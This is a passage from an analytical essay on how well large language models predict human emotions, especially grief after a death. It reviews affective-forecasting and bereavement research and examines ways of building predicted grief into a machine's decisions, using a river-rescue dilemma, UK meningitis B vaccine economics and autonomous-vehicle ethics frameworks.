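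*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) removes one such clue by hiding the feeling word in a personal post, then compares an LLM's guess with the word the writer used. The remaining text can still contain hints, as when one writer says they feel [hidden word] "and lost".

Sun and colleagues also tested whether appraisals help LLMs. Claude estimated the strength of both positive and negative feelings more accurately when it received the narrator's own 22 ratings. But the models generally did worse when they received appraisals they had written themselves. GPT-5.2's score for naming negative emotions dropped by 0.103, which put it below the human observers. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion when they wrote out their reasoning, which may have misled them.

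The LLMs had most trouble judging who was responsible, how much control the narrator had, and how certain the situation was. All three would matter to parents who learned that a robot had reached the river in time but gone to the other car. An LLM that underestimated how much they blamed the robot could predict their sadness correctly without predicting their anger.

The choice of target affects what such a test can show. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4's judgements were closer to observers' than to those of the people who had lived through the events. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, gave LLMs stories about the same split-or-steal game but scored their answers against appraisal theory. A model could do well on that test by knowing the theory, even if real players feel something different. Narrators' reports are a better target, although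 they also contain errors.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most recent models in these comparisons with people's own reports. Stronger models have since been released and may have closed some of the gaps.

### Gains, losses and a cheerful baseline

An LLM can rank events sensibly by how people would feel about them and still misjudge how strong those feelings would be. People usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that LLMs rating outcomes one at a time rated gains as more intense than equal losses. As with people, each further increase in an outcome's size made less difference to the rating.

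A rescue can be described as a gain or a loss. If an LLM exaggerates gains, it might give "the parents' daughter is saved" a stronger rating than "the parents' daughter drowns", even though the robot's choice decides which of the two happens. Engineers could check for this by asking the LLM to rate each outcome described as a gain and as a loss. But they can't use Marks and Vollberg's results to estimate how large the effect would be for a death.

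The gap between gains and losses largely disappeared when the models had to choose between options, and their own ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did. So a feeling that an LLM describes in one answer may have little effect on the choice it makes in another.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports a different bias. Several generations of OpenAI's models rated their own supposed happiness from a much higher baseline than people do, and newer versions were no closer to the human level. Predicting someone else's happiness is a different task, but a common way to get a prediction is to tell the model to imagine being the person, as Sun and colleagues did, so some of this bias could carry over.

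### The average parent and these parents

Models generally predict the feelings of an average person better than those of a particular person. Houlihan and colleagues tested this by showing observers a photograph and short description of each of 20 players, including a Google software engineer and a city councillor. Observers expected the engineer to feel more envy than the councillor after being cheated. The model could reproduce some of these differences when given observers' views of what each player cared about, but its agreement with observers on the differences was only 0.439, compared with 0.854 for emotions overall. Observers often disagreed with each other, which limited how well any model could do.

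LLMs also underestimate how much people differ. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and its answers varied less than people's did. Sun and colleagues tested whether four smaller models could reproduce the spread of the strangers' appraisals of each story. The models were close to chance at identifying which appraisals people would disagree about, and giving them an observer's age, background and personality did not reliably help. The test did not include GPT-5.2 or Claude, so we don't know whether larger models do better.

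Predicting average reactions may be enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether relatives generally prefer one visiting policy to another doesn't need to predict each person's reaction. But a robot that could predict only the average parent's grief would give every child with living parents the same extra weight. Its designers could write that weight into a harm-counting rule in advance, and the robot wouldn't need to predict grief at all.

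To do more than this, the predictor would need personal information that distinguishes the girl's parents from other parents, and Spooner's grandmother from other grandmothers. Its accuracy would probably be closer to the lower of Houlihan and colleagues' two figures.

### Has anyone tested a prediction of grief?

None of these studies reports how accurately a model predicts grief after a death. Some of the ETHICS scenarios involve fatal events, but the task tests only whether the model ranks pairs of scenarios correctly. Some narrators in CAREBench may have written about losing someone, but the main results don't separate bereavement from other bad experiences. The clinical literature may include a test of grief prediction.

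*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines the mental health treatments that LLMs recommend, and its cases include a grieving patient. One model, Kimi K3, advised clinicians to look for factors that make severe grief more likely, such as a sudden or violent death, little social support, or a very dependent relationship. This knowledge is relevant to the drowning of a child, which fits the first factor. But listing risk factors is much easier than estimating how badly a particular mother will suffer, and the study was about treatment advice, not predictions of grief.

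Studies of related tools have also been slow to test the newest models and include the people most affected. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of LLM tools that help people track and reflect on their moods. Only one study used GPT-5, and most participants were young people at universities, few of whom are likely to have lost a child.

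A useful test would give the model only what a rescuer could know at the time, such as who was in each car and what happened to them. Researchers would compare its forecasts with what bereaved relatives reported feeling months and years later. They would also have to include people who were not devastated by their loss, because otherwise a model that always predicted terrible grief would look very accurate.

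## Where predicted feelings differ from what people feel

To check a forecast of grief, people first have to decide which feeling it should match. After a drowning like the one in the film, they could choose from at least four.

| Feeling | Who reports it | Where a model could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What an onlooker feels | A stranger who sees or reads about the death | Viewers' reactions to video clips |
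| What people say they would feel | Someone who imagines losing a child | Surveys about imagined events |
| What the bereaved feel at the time | A parent in the first weeks or months | Interviews and diaries from that period |
| What the bereaved feel years later | The same parent, long afterwards | Studies that follow families for years |

An LLM learns from text that mixes all four, mostly without labels to show which is which. Its answer about the girl's mother may draw as much on novels, or on strangers' comments on news stories, as on what mothers who have lost a child have written.

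Psychologists study some of these gaps in research on affective forecasting, which is how people predict they will feel after an event. Their best-known finding is that people expect bad events to upset them more, and for longer, than the events do.

### Readers of a story about an infant's death

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reported six studies of such predictions. The study closest to the river case used a fake newspaper story about a baby boy who suffocates when a portable playpen collapses at his babysitter's home. In one version, nobody is much to blame, because the parents had chosen a brand that a consumer magazine called especially safe, and the sitter had locked the playpen properly and left the baby for two minutes. In the other, the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale, and the sitter forgot the lock and watched soap operas for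 an hour.

The participants were 143 students at the University of Virginia, all women because the story had barely affected men in a pilot test. They first rated their current feelings on 9-point scales. Then 114 read short summaries of both versions and predicted how they would feel after reading one in full. The other 29 read one version in full, answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and rated their feelings again.

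| Version of the story | Predicted rise in distress | Actual rise in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Caretakers to blame | 2.21 | 0.12 |
| Caretakers not to blame | 2.42 | 1.34 |

Gilbert and colleagues think that blaming somebody helps people keep believing the world is fair, and that the forecasters didn't foresee this relief.

The overestimate is clear, but the explanation is less certain. The difference between the two groups of readers only just reached statistical significance. The researchers' index of "distress" covered only fear and worry. They left out the other ratings and never asked about sadness. The versions also differed in more than blame. The baby in the blameless version was healthy and had upper-middle-class parents, while the other baby had severe brain damage and two or three years to live, and his parents lived in a trailer.

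Those differences are another reason for a robot not to rely on onlookers' feelings. The story about the disabled baby hardly upset its readers. A system that used such reactions to weigh deaths would give the baby's death very little weight, whatever his parents felt. The experiment compared onlookers' predictions with onlookers' reactions, so it provides no evidence about the parents' feelings.

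### Why people expect distress to last

According to Gilbert and colleagues, people have a "psychological immune system", a set of mental habits that make bad events easier to bear. For example, someone who loses a job might decide it was never a good one. People mostly don't notice these habits, so they fail to account for them when predicting how they will feel, which the researchers call immune neglect.

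Their clearest evidence comes from a study in which women applied for a small paid job and the researchers rejected all of them. Half believed that one business student would decide alone, using questions that had little to do with the job. The rest believed that three students would have to agree on a rejection, using relevant questions. Both groups predicted that rejection would lower their happiness by about 2 points on a 10-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later. After ten minutes, those who had made predictions were 1.26 points less happy if the decision was fair and no less happy if it was unfair, presumably because an unfair judge is easier to dismiss.

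Another explanation is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other things will affect us. Football fans who imagine a win don't think about their deadlines at work. Gilbert and colleagues apply the idea to a mother seven years after the death of her youngest child. People who imagine her life think only of the death and overlook her other child's school play, a new project at work and the taste of a caramel on a summer day.

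That mother is an illustration, and none of the six studies included bereaved parents. The longest-lasting event they covered was failing to get tenure, a permanent university post. Assistant professors predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 out of 7 over the five years after being refused tenure. People who had been refused it in the past five years averaged 4.71, but there were only seven of them.

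### Feelings in general and feelings about the loss

In many of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be, then later ask how happy they are "in general", without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the prediction question to be about the event. They tested this on 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. The students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. The students overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without reference to the election.

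*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports the same team's repeat of the playpen experiment with more readers. Forecasters' predictions of how bad they would feel averaged 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Readers who first answered the original questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So people predicted their first reaction fairly well but not how quickly it would fade.

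Wilson and Gilbert defended the original finding in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), where they accused Levine's team of leaving out contrary studies and misclassifying others. Levine's team replied that the pattern it found holds even with the changes Wilson and Gilbert wanted. The two sides still agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026), Moeck, Grewal and colleagues describe overestimation as the predominant finding, though some studies found accurate forecasts or underestimates.

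People can accurately predict their feelings even about a real tragedy. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 American adults for ten years. Their average forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were within about 0.2 points, on a 5-point scale, of what they later felt, even seven years ahead. They also correctly predicted that their anger would fade less than their fear. But they made these forecasts after the attacks, when they already knew how they felt, unlike a parent asked to imagine a drowning. Few of them are likely to have lost a relative.

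The dispute matters for a feeling predictor because a bereaved mother can truthfully give two very different answers. She may say "fine" when asked how she is these days, but say her daughter's death is the worst thing that ever happened to her when asked about it. Engineers have to choose which answer the model should predict, and a model trained on the first will predict much less grief than one trained on the second.

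Even a simple report of past feelings depends on when researchers ask. Moeck and colleagues had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how bad they would feel the next day. Their predictions averaged 29.5 out of 100, and so did their recollections at the end of the day. But when a phone app asked them at random moments how bad they felt right then, the average was 23.7. A model trained on people's accounts of their day would probably learn the higher figure.

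People seem to remember grief more reliably than the gap between predicted and actual feelings might suggest. In *It was never that bad*, 37 widows and widowers described their grief after six months, then tried to recall it about four and a half years later. They were far less distressed by then, but they remembered their earlier grief rather accurately. But their current grief predicted what they recalled slightly better than their original answers did, so someone who is still suffering may describe their earlier grief as worse than someone who has recovered would.

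### How people recover from a death

The psychologist George Bonanno is the best-known defender of the view that most bereaved people cope well. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (2002), which he wrote with colleagues, reports on 205 people interviewed before their husband or wife died and again 6 and 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had few symptoms of depression at any point. About one in six became depressed and stayed depressed. Others recovered gradually, and some who had been depressed before the death improved after it.

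Later research supports the idea that lasting, severe grief affects a minority of bereaved people. In a thesis on the death of a spouse, Connolly cites estimates that 7–10% of bereaved people have prolonged symptoms. *Grief and Avoidant Death Attitudes Combine to Predict the Fading Affect Bias* (2018) found that unpleasant feelings about a death had faded more the longer ago the death occurred.

Critics dispute how common resilience is. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar, in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought* (2016), showed that estimates depend heavily on statistical assumptions. The usual method sorts people into groups and assumes, among other things, that wellbeing varies by the same amount within each group. When they relaxed these assumptions, far fewer people counted as resilient. Estimates also depend on what the questionnaire measures, because a widow can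 have no symptoms of depression and still miss her husband every day.

### Is the loss of a child an exception?

The death of a spouse late in life is often expected. A child's death usually isn't, and the evidence on parents is bleaker.

Rogers, Floyd and colleagues compared 428 bereaved parents in Wisconsin with similar parents who had not lost a child, in *Long-Term Effects of the Death of a Child on Parents' Adjustment in Midlife* (2008). On average 18 years after the death, the bereaved parents had more symptoms of depression, poorer wellbeing and more health problems. Recovery was unrelated to how long ago the child had died, but parents with other children tended to recover better.

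Some of the harm of losing a child is physical. *Death of an offspring and parental risk of ischemic heart diseases* (Wei, Janszky and colleagues, 2021) found, in Danish and Swedish records on 6.7 million parents, that those who had lost a child were more likely to develop ischemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle.

*The mother's risk of premature death after child loss across two centuries* (2019) compares the death rates of Icelandic parents who had lost a child with those of the parents' siblings, which partly accounts for family background. Bereaved mothers were more likely to die before the age of 50. After 50, bereaved parents as a whole died at about the same rate as their siblings, but among those born after 1930 the rate was 11% higher, and 21% higher for fathers.

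Death rates were especially high among parents born after 1930 who had lost a child and had no living children at 50. The researchers suspect that long-term isolation is part of the reason. The example of the mother and the school play assumes that, unlike these parents, she still has a child to watch.

These studies suggest that losing a child is an exception to the rule that people mostly recover. They don't show whether bereaved parents recover faster than they expected, as people usually do, because none of the studies has predictions that parents made before the death. Parents might be right that they would never fully recover but wrong that they would never be happy again.

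A small amount of lasting grief can matter more than the speed of recovery. Suppose a mother's distress starts at 10 points and halves every year. It adds up to about 14 point-years over the rest of her life. If her distress falls towards 1 instead of 0, and she lives another 40 years, the total is about 53. Most of that total comes from lasting low-level distress, which a single question about general happiness could easily miss.

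### Errors that the model adds

A model that learned from perfectly accurate reports of grief would still make mistakes, partly because of averaging. Suppose that four years after a death, nine widows out of ten rate their distress at 2 out of 10 and the tenth rates hers at 9. A model that always predicts the average, 2.7, is off by 0.7 for nine of them and by 6.3 for the tenth. Its typical error is small, but it greatly underestimates the distress of the only widow in serious trouble.

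Trying to improve a model's predictions by telling it more about the person can introduce stereotypes. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotions without naming the emotion. They then asked Llama 3.1 405B, an LLM from Meta, to identify the emotion in each scenario while answering as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or someone with a low income.

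With no persona, Llama put 87.1% of scenarios in the correct one of six broad emotion categories. It was less accurate with female personas than male ones, with Black personas than White ones, and with low-income or less educated personas than higher-income or more educated ones. With an Asian persona, it tended to label sadness, fear and anger as shame. With a physically disabled persona, it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration.

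Some of these mistakes resemble human ones. When 60 people labelled a sample of the scenarios, Black participants also tended to read fear as anger, and women tended to read anger as fear. Both tendencies were stronger in the people than in Llama. Only two participants were Asian, too few to show whether the shame pattern also occurs in people. The "right" answers were only the emotions that GPT-4o was meant to describe.

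Okawa and colleagues tested how Llama imitates members of a group reading about somebody else's situation. They did not test whether it can predict what an Asian mother would feel if her own daughter drowned, and the study has no reports from such mothers. Their results are still a good reason to test a feeling predictor separately for each group. If a model predicted shame when a mother felt sadness, a rule based on sadness could leave out her grief.

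LLMs may also exaggerate how bad unfairness feels. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,017 people and four LLMs how one player divided 30 points with another. It asked them to rate their own feelings from −100 to 100, then choose whether to give up some of their own points to punish the player who divided the 30 points. After unfair divisions, the LLMs' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's.

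These ratings are the models' reports about themselves, not predictions of how people would feel, and they don't show that the models felt anything. As with LLMs' cheerful ratings of their own happiness, the exaggeration may or may not carry over to predictions about other people. The four models are now old, and in CAREBench two newer models judged the strength of narrators' feelings better than strangers did. A direct test would be to ask LLMs to predict the ratings that the 1,017 people gave.

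In the same game, people and LLMs punished unfair players more often when they had to report their feelings, and the effect was larger for three of the four LLMs than for people. So asking an LLM to describe its feelings before it recommends whom to rescue might change the recommendation, even if engineers didn't intend the description to affect it.

### If people recover, does the loss matter less?

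An engineer who read the research on recovery might conclude that a robot should give grief less weight. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defends the more general idea that priorities should be based on how people actually feel, because their intuitive forecasts of feelings are biased.

This is right about grief as a kind of suffering. If a parent suffers for a third as long as people predict, at the same intensity, there is a third as much suffering to prevent. In the earlier sum, each mourner's grief counted as a fifth of a death, and 20 mourners were enough to send the robot to the girl. If the true figure were a fifteenth, she would need 51 mourners. Any system that adds up grief therefore needs to forecast how long it lasts, which people tend to get wrong.

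But grief is also evidence of how much somebody mattered, and recovery doesn't weaken that evidence in the same way. Gilbert and Wilson say distress fades because people find ways to bear a loss and turn their attention to other things. Neither process makes the dead child less valuable to her mother, who may enjoy the school play seven years later and still be willing to give up almost anything to have her daughter back.

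A person's distress is an unreliable measure of how bad an event was, even for that person. The Happier Lives Institute lists the region-beta paradox, a finding that intense feelings can fade faster than mild ones. One explanation is that only a serious loss triggers the mental habits that help people cope. If so, a robot that ranked losses by how long people stayed upset could rank some serious losses below milder ones.

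The philosopher Berislav Marušić describes a related puzzle in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018). His grief for his mother faded within weeks, though the reason for it, her death, had not changed. Dan Moller argues in *Love and Death* (2007) that people have some reason to regret recovering quickly from a partner's death, because they stop registering how much they have lost. In some marriages, a quick recovery may reveal that the partner mattered less than the survivor believed. But if that explained every quick recovery, Bonanno's figures would imply that it was true of nearly half of marriages, which is hard to believe.

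Strong grief can also be a poor guide to the value of the person who died, because the risk factors for severe grief, such as a sudden death, don't make that person more valuable. If one widow in ten is still in despair after four years, we can't infer that her husband was worth more than the other nine husbands.

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* takes the opposite view for some personal decisions and proposes measuring subjective value by happiness. This has some appeal when a woman is deciding whether to have a child and wants to know what being a mother would feel like, because she can later report how it went. The girl in the river would not be alive after the rescue, so a measure based only on how people feel then would put her own loss at zero.

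## Ways to put predicted feelings into the decision

A robot that could forecast everyone's grief perfectly would still need a combination rule to decide how that grief affects its choice. Designers have four main kinds of rule, and different kinds can send the robot to different cars.

| Combination rule | What a predicted feeling does | When the robot goes to the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Grief in the sum | Makes a death count for more than one life | The grief for her is worth over 3.1 lives, if nobody mourns Spooner |
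| Claims or weights | Decides how strongly the robot should protect each person | Her weight is over 4.1 times his, or she simply ranks above him |
| Limit or tie-breaker | Rules out some options, or decides between nearly equal ones | The limit forbids leaving her, or the odds are close |
| Handover | Makes the robot ask a person | The person chooses her |

### Adding grief to the sum

The most direct rule treats grief as one more harm. Suppose the grief for Spooner would be as bad as losing A more lives, and the grief for the girl as bad as losing C more. Saving him then prevents a loss of 1 + A with a probability of 0.45, and saving her prevents a loss of 1 + C with a probability of 0.11. The robot should go to the girl if:

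(1 + C) / (1 + A) > 0.45 / 0.11, or about 4.1

If nobody mourns Spooner, A is zero and C has to be greater than about 3.1, so the grief for the girl would have to be worse than three further deaths. But Spooner has a grandmother, and if her grief were as bad as the loss of half a life, C would have to be greater than 5.1, because his better odds give grief for him more weight.

Giving all grief more weight may not help the girl either. If her death would cause four times as much grief as Spooner's, the robot always goes to Spooner, because the ratio (1 + 4A) / (1 + A) stays below 4 however large A becomes. If it would cause five times as much, the robot goes to the girl only when the grief for Spooner counts as more than 3.4 lives and the grief for her as more than 17. The earlier sum favoured the girl only because she had 20 mourners and he had one.

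The amount of grief needed is easier to judge in QALYs. On the earlier figures, the girl's remaining life is 114 years too short to justify going to her, so other people's grief has to make up 114 QALYs. Suppose each of her parents has 40 years left and grief takes away a fifth of the quality of every year. Together they would lose 16 QALYs. Even if grief made the rest of their lives no better than being dead, they would lose only 80.

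Parents may feel that such sums understate what a child means to them. Many would die to save a daughter, which suggests that her life is worth at least one more life to each of them. But if two parents would each give up one life and no more, C is only 2. This test also measures how much they value her, not how much they would suffer.

A modest grief term therefore doesn't give Spooner the answer he wanted, but it can change the decision when the two chances of survival are closer. If the grief for the girl counts as half a life and nobody would mourn Spooner, the robot should save her once her chance of survival passes 30%, even though his is 45%.

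### The meningitis B vaccine

British health economists have included a family's losses in a calculation like this to help decide whether to vaccinate babies against meningococcal group B disease (MenB). This bacterial infection is rare but can kill quickly, and about a tenth of survivors have major disabilities such as amputations, deafness or epilepsy.

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the UK government, compares a vaccine's cost with the QALYs it gains. Economists can work backwards from this to the highest price worth paying for a dose:

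highest price = (value of a QALY × QALYs gained + savings) / number of doses − cost of giving a dose

The economists usually value a QALY at £20,000 here and count avoided treatment costs as savings. The answer can be negative. JCVI's *position statement on use of Bexsero® meningococcal B vaccine in the UK* (2014) reports that in July 2013 the committee provisionally considered the vaccine unlikely to be cost-effective even at £0 a dose.

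JCVI then consulted those who had given it evidence and asked for six changes to the model. One was to include the quality of life that family members lose. The others included a higher rate of disease, better data on lasting disabilities, and some of the cost of lawsuits against the health service. In the revised model, vaccinating babies could be cost-effective at a low price, but never at the manufacturer's list price. JCVI recommended the vaccine for babies on that basis in March 2014, and the programme began in September 2015.

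The six changes were made together, so we can't tell whether counting the family's losses reversed the result. Christensen and Trotter (2017) give a better idea of the effect of counting such losses in *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of catch-up ‘MenB’ (Bexsero) vaccination in England*. They modelled an extra programme for one-year-olds under cautious assumptions, valuing a QALY at £30,000. Including the losses of family and friends raised the highest cost-effective price from £2 to £6 a dose. The extra £4 implies that family and friends gained roughly one QALY for every 7,500 doses.

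Even after tripling, the price of £6 is far below the £75 a dose that the researchers also used in their calculations. Economists give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, and reducing this discount had a larger effect. When Christensen and Trotter lowered it from 3.5% to 1.5% a year, the highest price rose from £2 to £11, with family losses left out. *Cost Effectiveness of 4CMenB Infant Vaccination in England* reports an even greater change, with the cost of a QALY falling from £360,595 to £18,645 when five categories of the disease's costs and health losses were added to a narrow model.

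The estimates of the family's losses came from people's reports about their own health. Al‐Janabi, Van Exel and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Health Spillovers for Economic Evaluation*, surveyed 1,587 relatives and friends of meningitis survivors. A model of the MenB vaccine used an early version of their data. When a survivor had lasting after-effects, 40% of relatives reported anxiety or depression, compared with 23% when the survivor had none. Each close relative lost an average of 0.041 QALYs a year, about 16% of the survivor's own loss. The researchers estimated that the whole family's losses might total 33% to 48% of the survivor's, but they had to extrapolate to relatives they hadn't surveyed.

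Even 48% is far below the 310% that the girl in the river would need. The 48% figure also doesn't measure grief, because Al-Janabi and colleagues excluded families in which the patient had died. *Assessing the Role of Infant and Toddler MenACWY Immunisation in the UK* comes closer to what the robot needs, because its model of a related vaccine has a separate term for the QALYs that caregivers lose when a patient dies.

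Christensen and Trotter report that in spring 2016 Parliament received the largest health petition in UK history, which asked for the vaccine to be extended from infants to all children up to the age of 11. Their model's results gave little support for this. The disease becomes less common after infancy, and under their main assumptions the highest price worth paying was £8 a dose for one-year-olds, £3 for two-year-olds, and below zero for older children. JCVI's chair, in a 2016 letter to the MP Sarah Wollaston (*Meningococcal B vaccination in the UK*), described even the original decision about a universal programme as difficult, partly because the programme's cost-effectiveness was borderline.

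The model included what families lose when a child falls ill but not how strongly the petitioners felt, so more signatures would not have changed the result. This protects children with rarer diseases and no campaign behind them, although a bereaved parent could reasonably ask why the committee counts one kind of distress and ignores another.

After an outbreak in Kent, JCVI (2026) went further, recommending routine vaccination at around 15 and counting "peace of mind" as one of the benefits. *Economic evaluation of meningococcal vaccines* reports that experts thought peace of mind might belong in economic models, but that evidence about it was limited. The value placed on it matters because many people worry about a disease that few will catch. If vaccination spared 500,000 families worry worth a thousandth of a QALY each, the total would be 500 QALYs, about as much as preventing the deaths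 of eight teenagers who each had 65 years left to live. Taurek's point that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine applies to sums like this.

The rule also needs a number for how much grief equals one death, and a feeling predictor that only ranks outcomes can't provide one. It favours people whose illness or death would upset many others. Al-Janabi and colleagues warn that including families' health losses could move money towards illnesses that burden relatives and away from those that affect only the patient. The same objection applies to including grief. A system could also improve its total by consoling mourners without saving anyone.

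### Ethical Valence Theory

A designer could instead use feelings or social attitudes to decide whom a machine should protect first, before it compares harms. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a system, Ethical Valence Theory, for crashes that an automated car can no longer avoid.

In their theory, all road users have a claim on the car not to harm them. The claim is stronger the worse the collision would be for that person:

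harm = c × Δv

Δv is the same change in velocity that the Munich planner uses. The constant c represents vulnerability and equals 1 / (1 − P), where P is the probability of a serious injury at that Δv. For a pedestrian whose velocity changes by 14.1 metres per second, c is about 1.11 and the harm is 15.7.

Each road user also has a valence, which here means a rank based on how acceptable society finds it to protect that person, not how pleasant a feeling is. In one possible ranking, young pedestrians (up to 18) come first, followed by old pedestrians (65 or over), young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

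A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest rank, unless this puts the car's passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher rank at severe risk.

A risk counts as severe if the change in velocity in a collision (Δv) exceeds a fixed limit, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for a frontal collision.

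In their worked scenario, a car with three passengers has to hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest rank and the car's own passengers have the lowest. A manoeuvre may also go slightly wrong and cause a different collision, so Evans and colleagues multiply each harm by its probability. At 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph, the expected harms are:

| What the car tries to hit | Its own passengers | People in the oncoming car | Pedestrian |
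|---|---|---|---|
| The oncoming car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| The pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| The wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

All three collisions pass the limits for severe risk. A car using risk-averse altruism therefore puts the passengers first and hits the pedestrian, while a car using threshold egoism puts the people with higher ranks first and hits the wall. At half the speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the altruistic car instead hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

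This follows from the definitions, but it might shock someone who bought an altruistic car. The car protects a child on foot in the slower crash but drives into her in the faster one, when she needs protection most. Near the severity limit, a slightly higher speed can also change who gets hurt.

The theory doesn't add up different people's claims. If each person in a vehicle suffers the harm shown in the table, the total for the three passengers, the two people in the oncoming car and the pedestrian is lowest when the car hits the pedestrian, at about 23, compared with about 39 when it hits the wall. Evans and colleagues reject such totals because they want each reason for an action to concern a single person. They take this idea from contractualism, the view that moral rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. But the number of people still affects the ranks, since a vehicle with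 more high-ranking occupants ranks above one with fewer.

Evans and colleagues base the claims on physical injury and the ranks on social expectations, which their example draws from the Moral Machine survey. Neither depends on anyone's predicted feelings, but a designer could base the ranks on predicted grief instead.

At the river, a robot using risk-averse altruism would swim to the girl, as Spooner wanted. She is a young passenger and he is an adult one, so she ranks higher, and the robot has no passengers of its own to protect. But it would also swim to her if her chance of survival were 1% and his were 99%, because it looks after the person with the highest rank before it considers anyone else. Few people who think 11% is a high enough chance to save her first would accept that.

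A numerical weight avoids this problem, because the robot can still multiply it by the odds. However, giving the girl's life a weight of 1 + C has the same effect as adding grief worth C lives, so she again needs a weight of more than 4.1. The advantage of a weight is that designers can set it in advance and cap it. With a cap of 2, nobody's popularity could make their life count for more than twice someone else's. Designers could take the weights from surveys of people's choices or from a model of their feelings.

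Ranks and weights based on social approval can also reproduce prejudice. Evans and colleagues don't settle what the ranks should depend on. They suggest income and occupation could be used, but recognise that German guidelines would forbid using most personal features. Using even a sensible feature can have bad effects. In an example they discuss from Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet causes less injury but gives riders a reason not to wear one.

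*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), a later account of the theory, denies that the car makes moral decisions. It argues that a machine does not understand dignity or justice, and that human experts should identify the morally important features when they design it. For example, a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women discriminates, even though it has no concept of age or gender. This is a good reason to hold designers responsible for the ranks. But the paper also says that no set of numbers can capture the context of a moral decision, while its own system has to reduce each crash to ranks and velocities.

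### The agent's feelings and the observer's

Moral Coppélia, a program that combines moral reasoning with a model of emotion, uses another kind of weighted sum. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, calculate how satisfied an agent expects to be with an action:

expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × usefulness to the agent + w₃ × expected emotional state

The morality score works much like a utilitarian calculation. The program estimates how well each possible action serves autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good, multiplies each estimate by the importance of that principle, and adds the results. The emotional score is higher when the agent's predicted feelings are closer to its target feelings.

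Pontier and colleagues use this to explain why people respond differently to two similar dilemmas. Most people would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how emotion can produce this difference. Morality and emotion each have a weight of 0.5, and acting scores 0.7 for morality while doing nothing scores 0.4. If pulling the switch and doing nothing both score 0.5 for emotion, pulling the switch has the higher total, 0.60 compared with 0.45. If pushing the stranger scores only 0.1 for emotion, its total is 0.40, and doing nothing is higher at 0.45.

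The program reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six medical cases. The researchers also tested it on 153 people who estimated how likely they were to commit a crime in four scenarios. The researchers fitted the weights to half the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. The full model, which also included the participants' honesty and humility, predicted better than versions that used only morality, reason or emotion.

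This is evidence that feelings help explain what people do, including when they break the law, but not that a machine should choose the same way. The program also models the decision-maker's feelings, so a robot that used it at the river would factor in its own simulated distress, and the girl's parents would affect the choice only through that distress. Engineers could replace the robot's emotional score with a prediction of the parents' grief, but that would be another version of the grief sum, and they would still need to choose the weight.

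Under Augmented Utilitarianism, a machine can value more than consequences. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) proposes a function that can also take account of the agent who acts, the action itself, the "patient" it affects, and the perceiver who judges it. The girl's death could therefore have different values depending on whether a robot or her father swam past her, and whether her mother or a stranger was judging.

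This fits the evidence that people judge a relative and an impartial rescuer differently. Aliman and Kester also cite research in which people considered a crash more serious if it involved a self-driving car than if a human was driving, whatever the cause. A rule that recorded only injuries would miss both differences.

Augmented Utilitarianism is a format for encoding the moral views a society wants a machine to follow. Aliman and Kester expect people to update those views as they discover mistakes. Despite its name, it is not a theory of what anyone ought to do, so it can't determine who should be rescued. If the mother's judgement favours her daughter and the grandmother's favours her grandson, engineers still have to decide whose judgement to use, or how to combine the two. They could fit the function to almost any pattern of choices, including a prejudiced one.

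### Limits and tie-breakers

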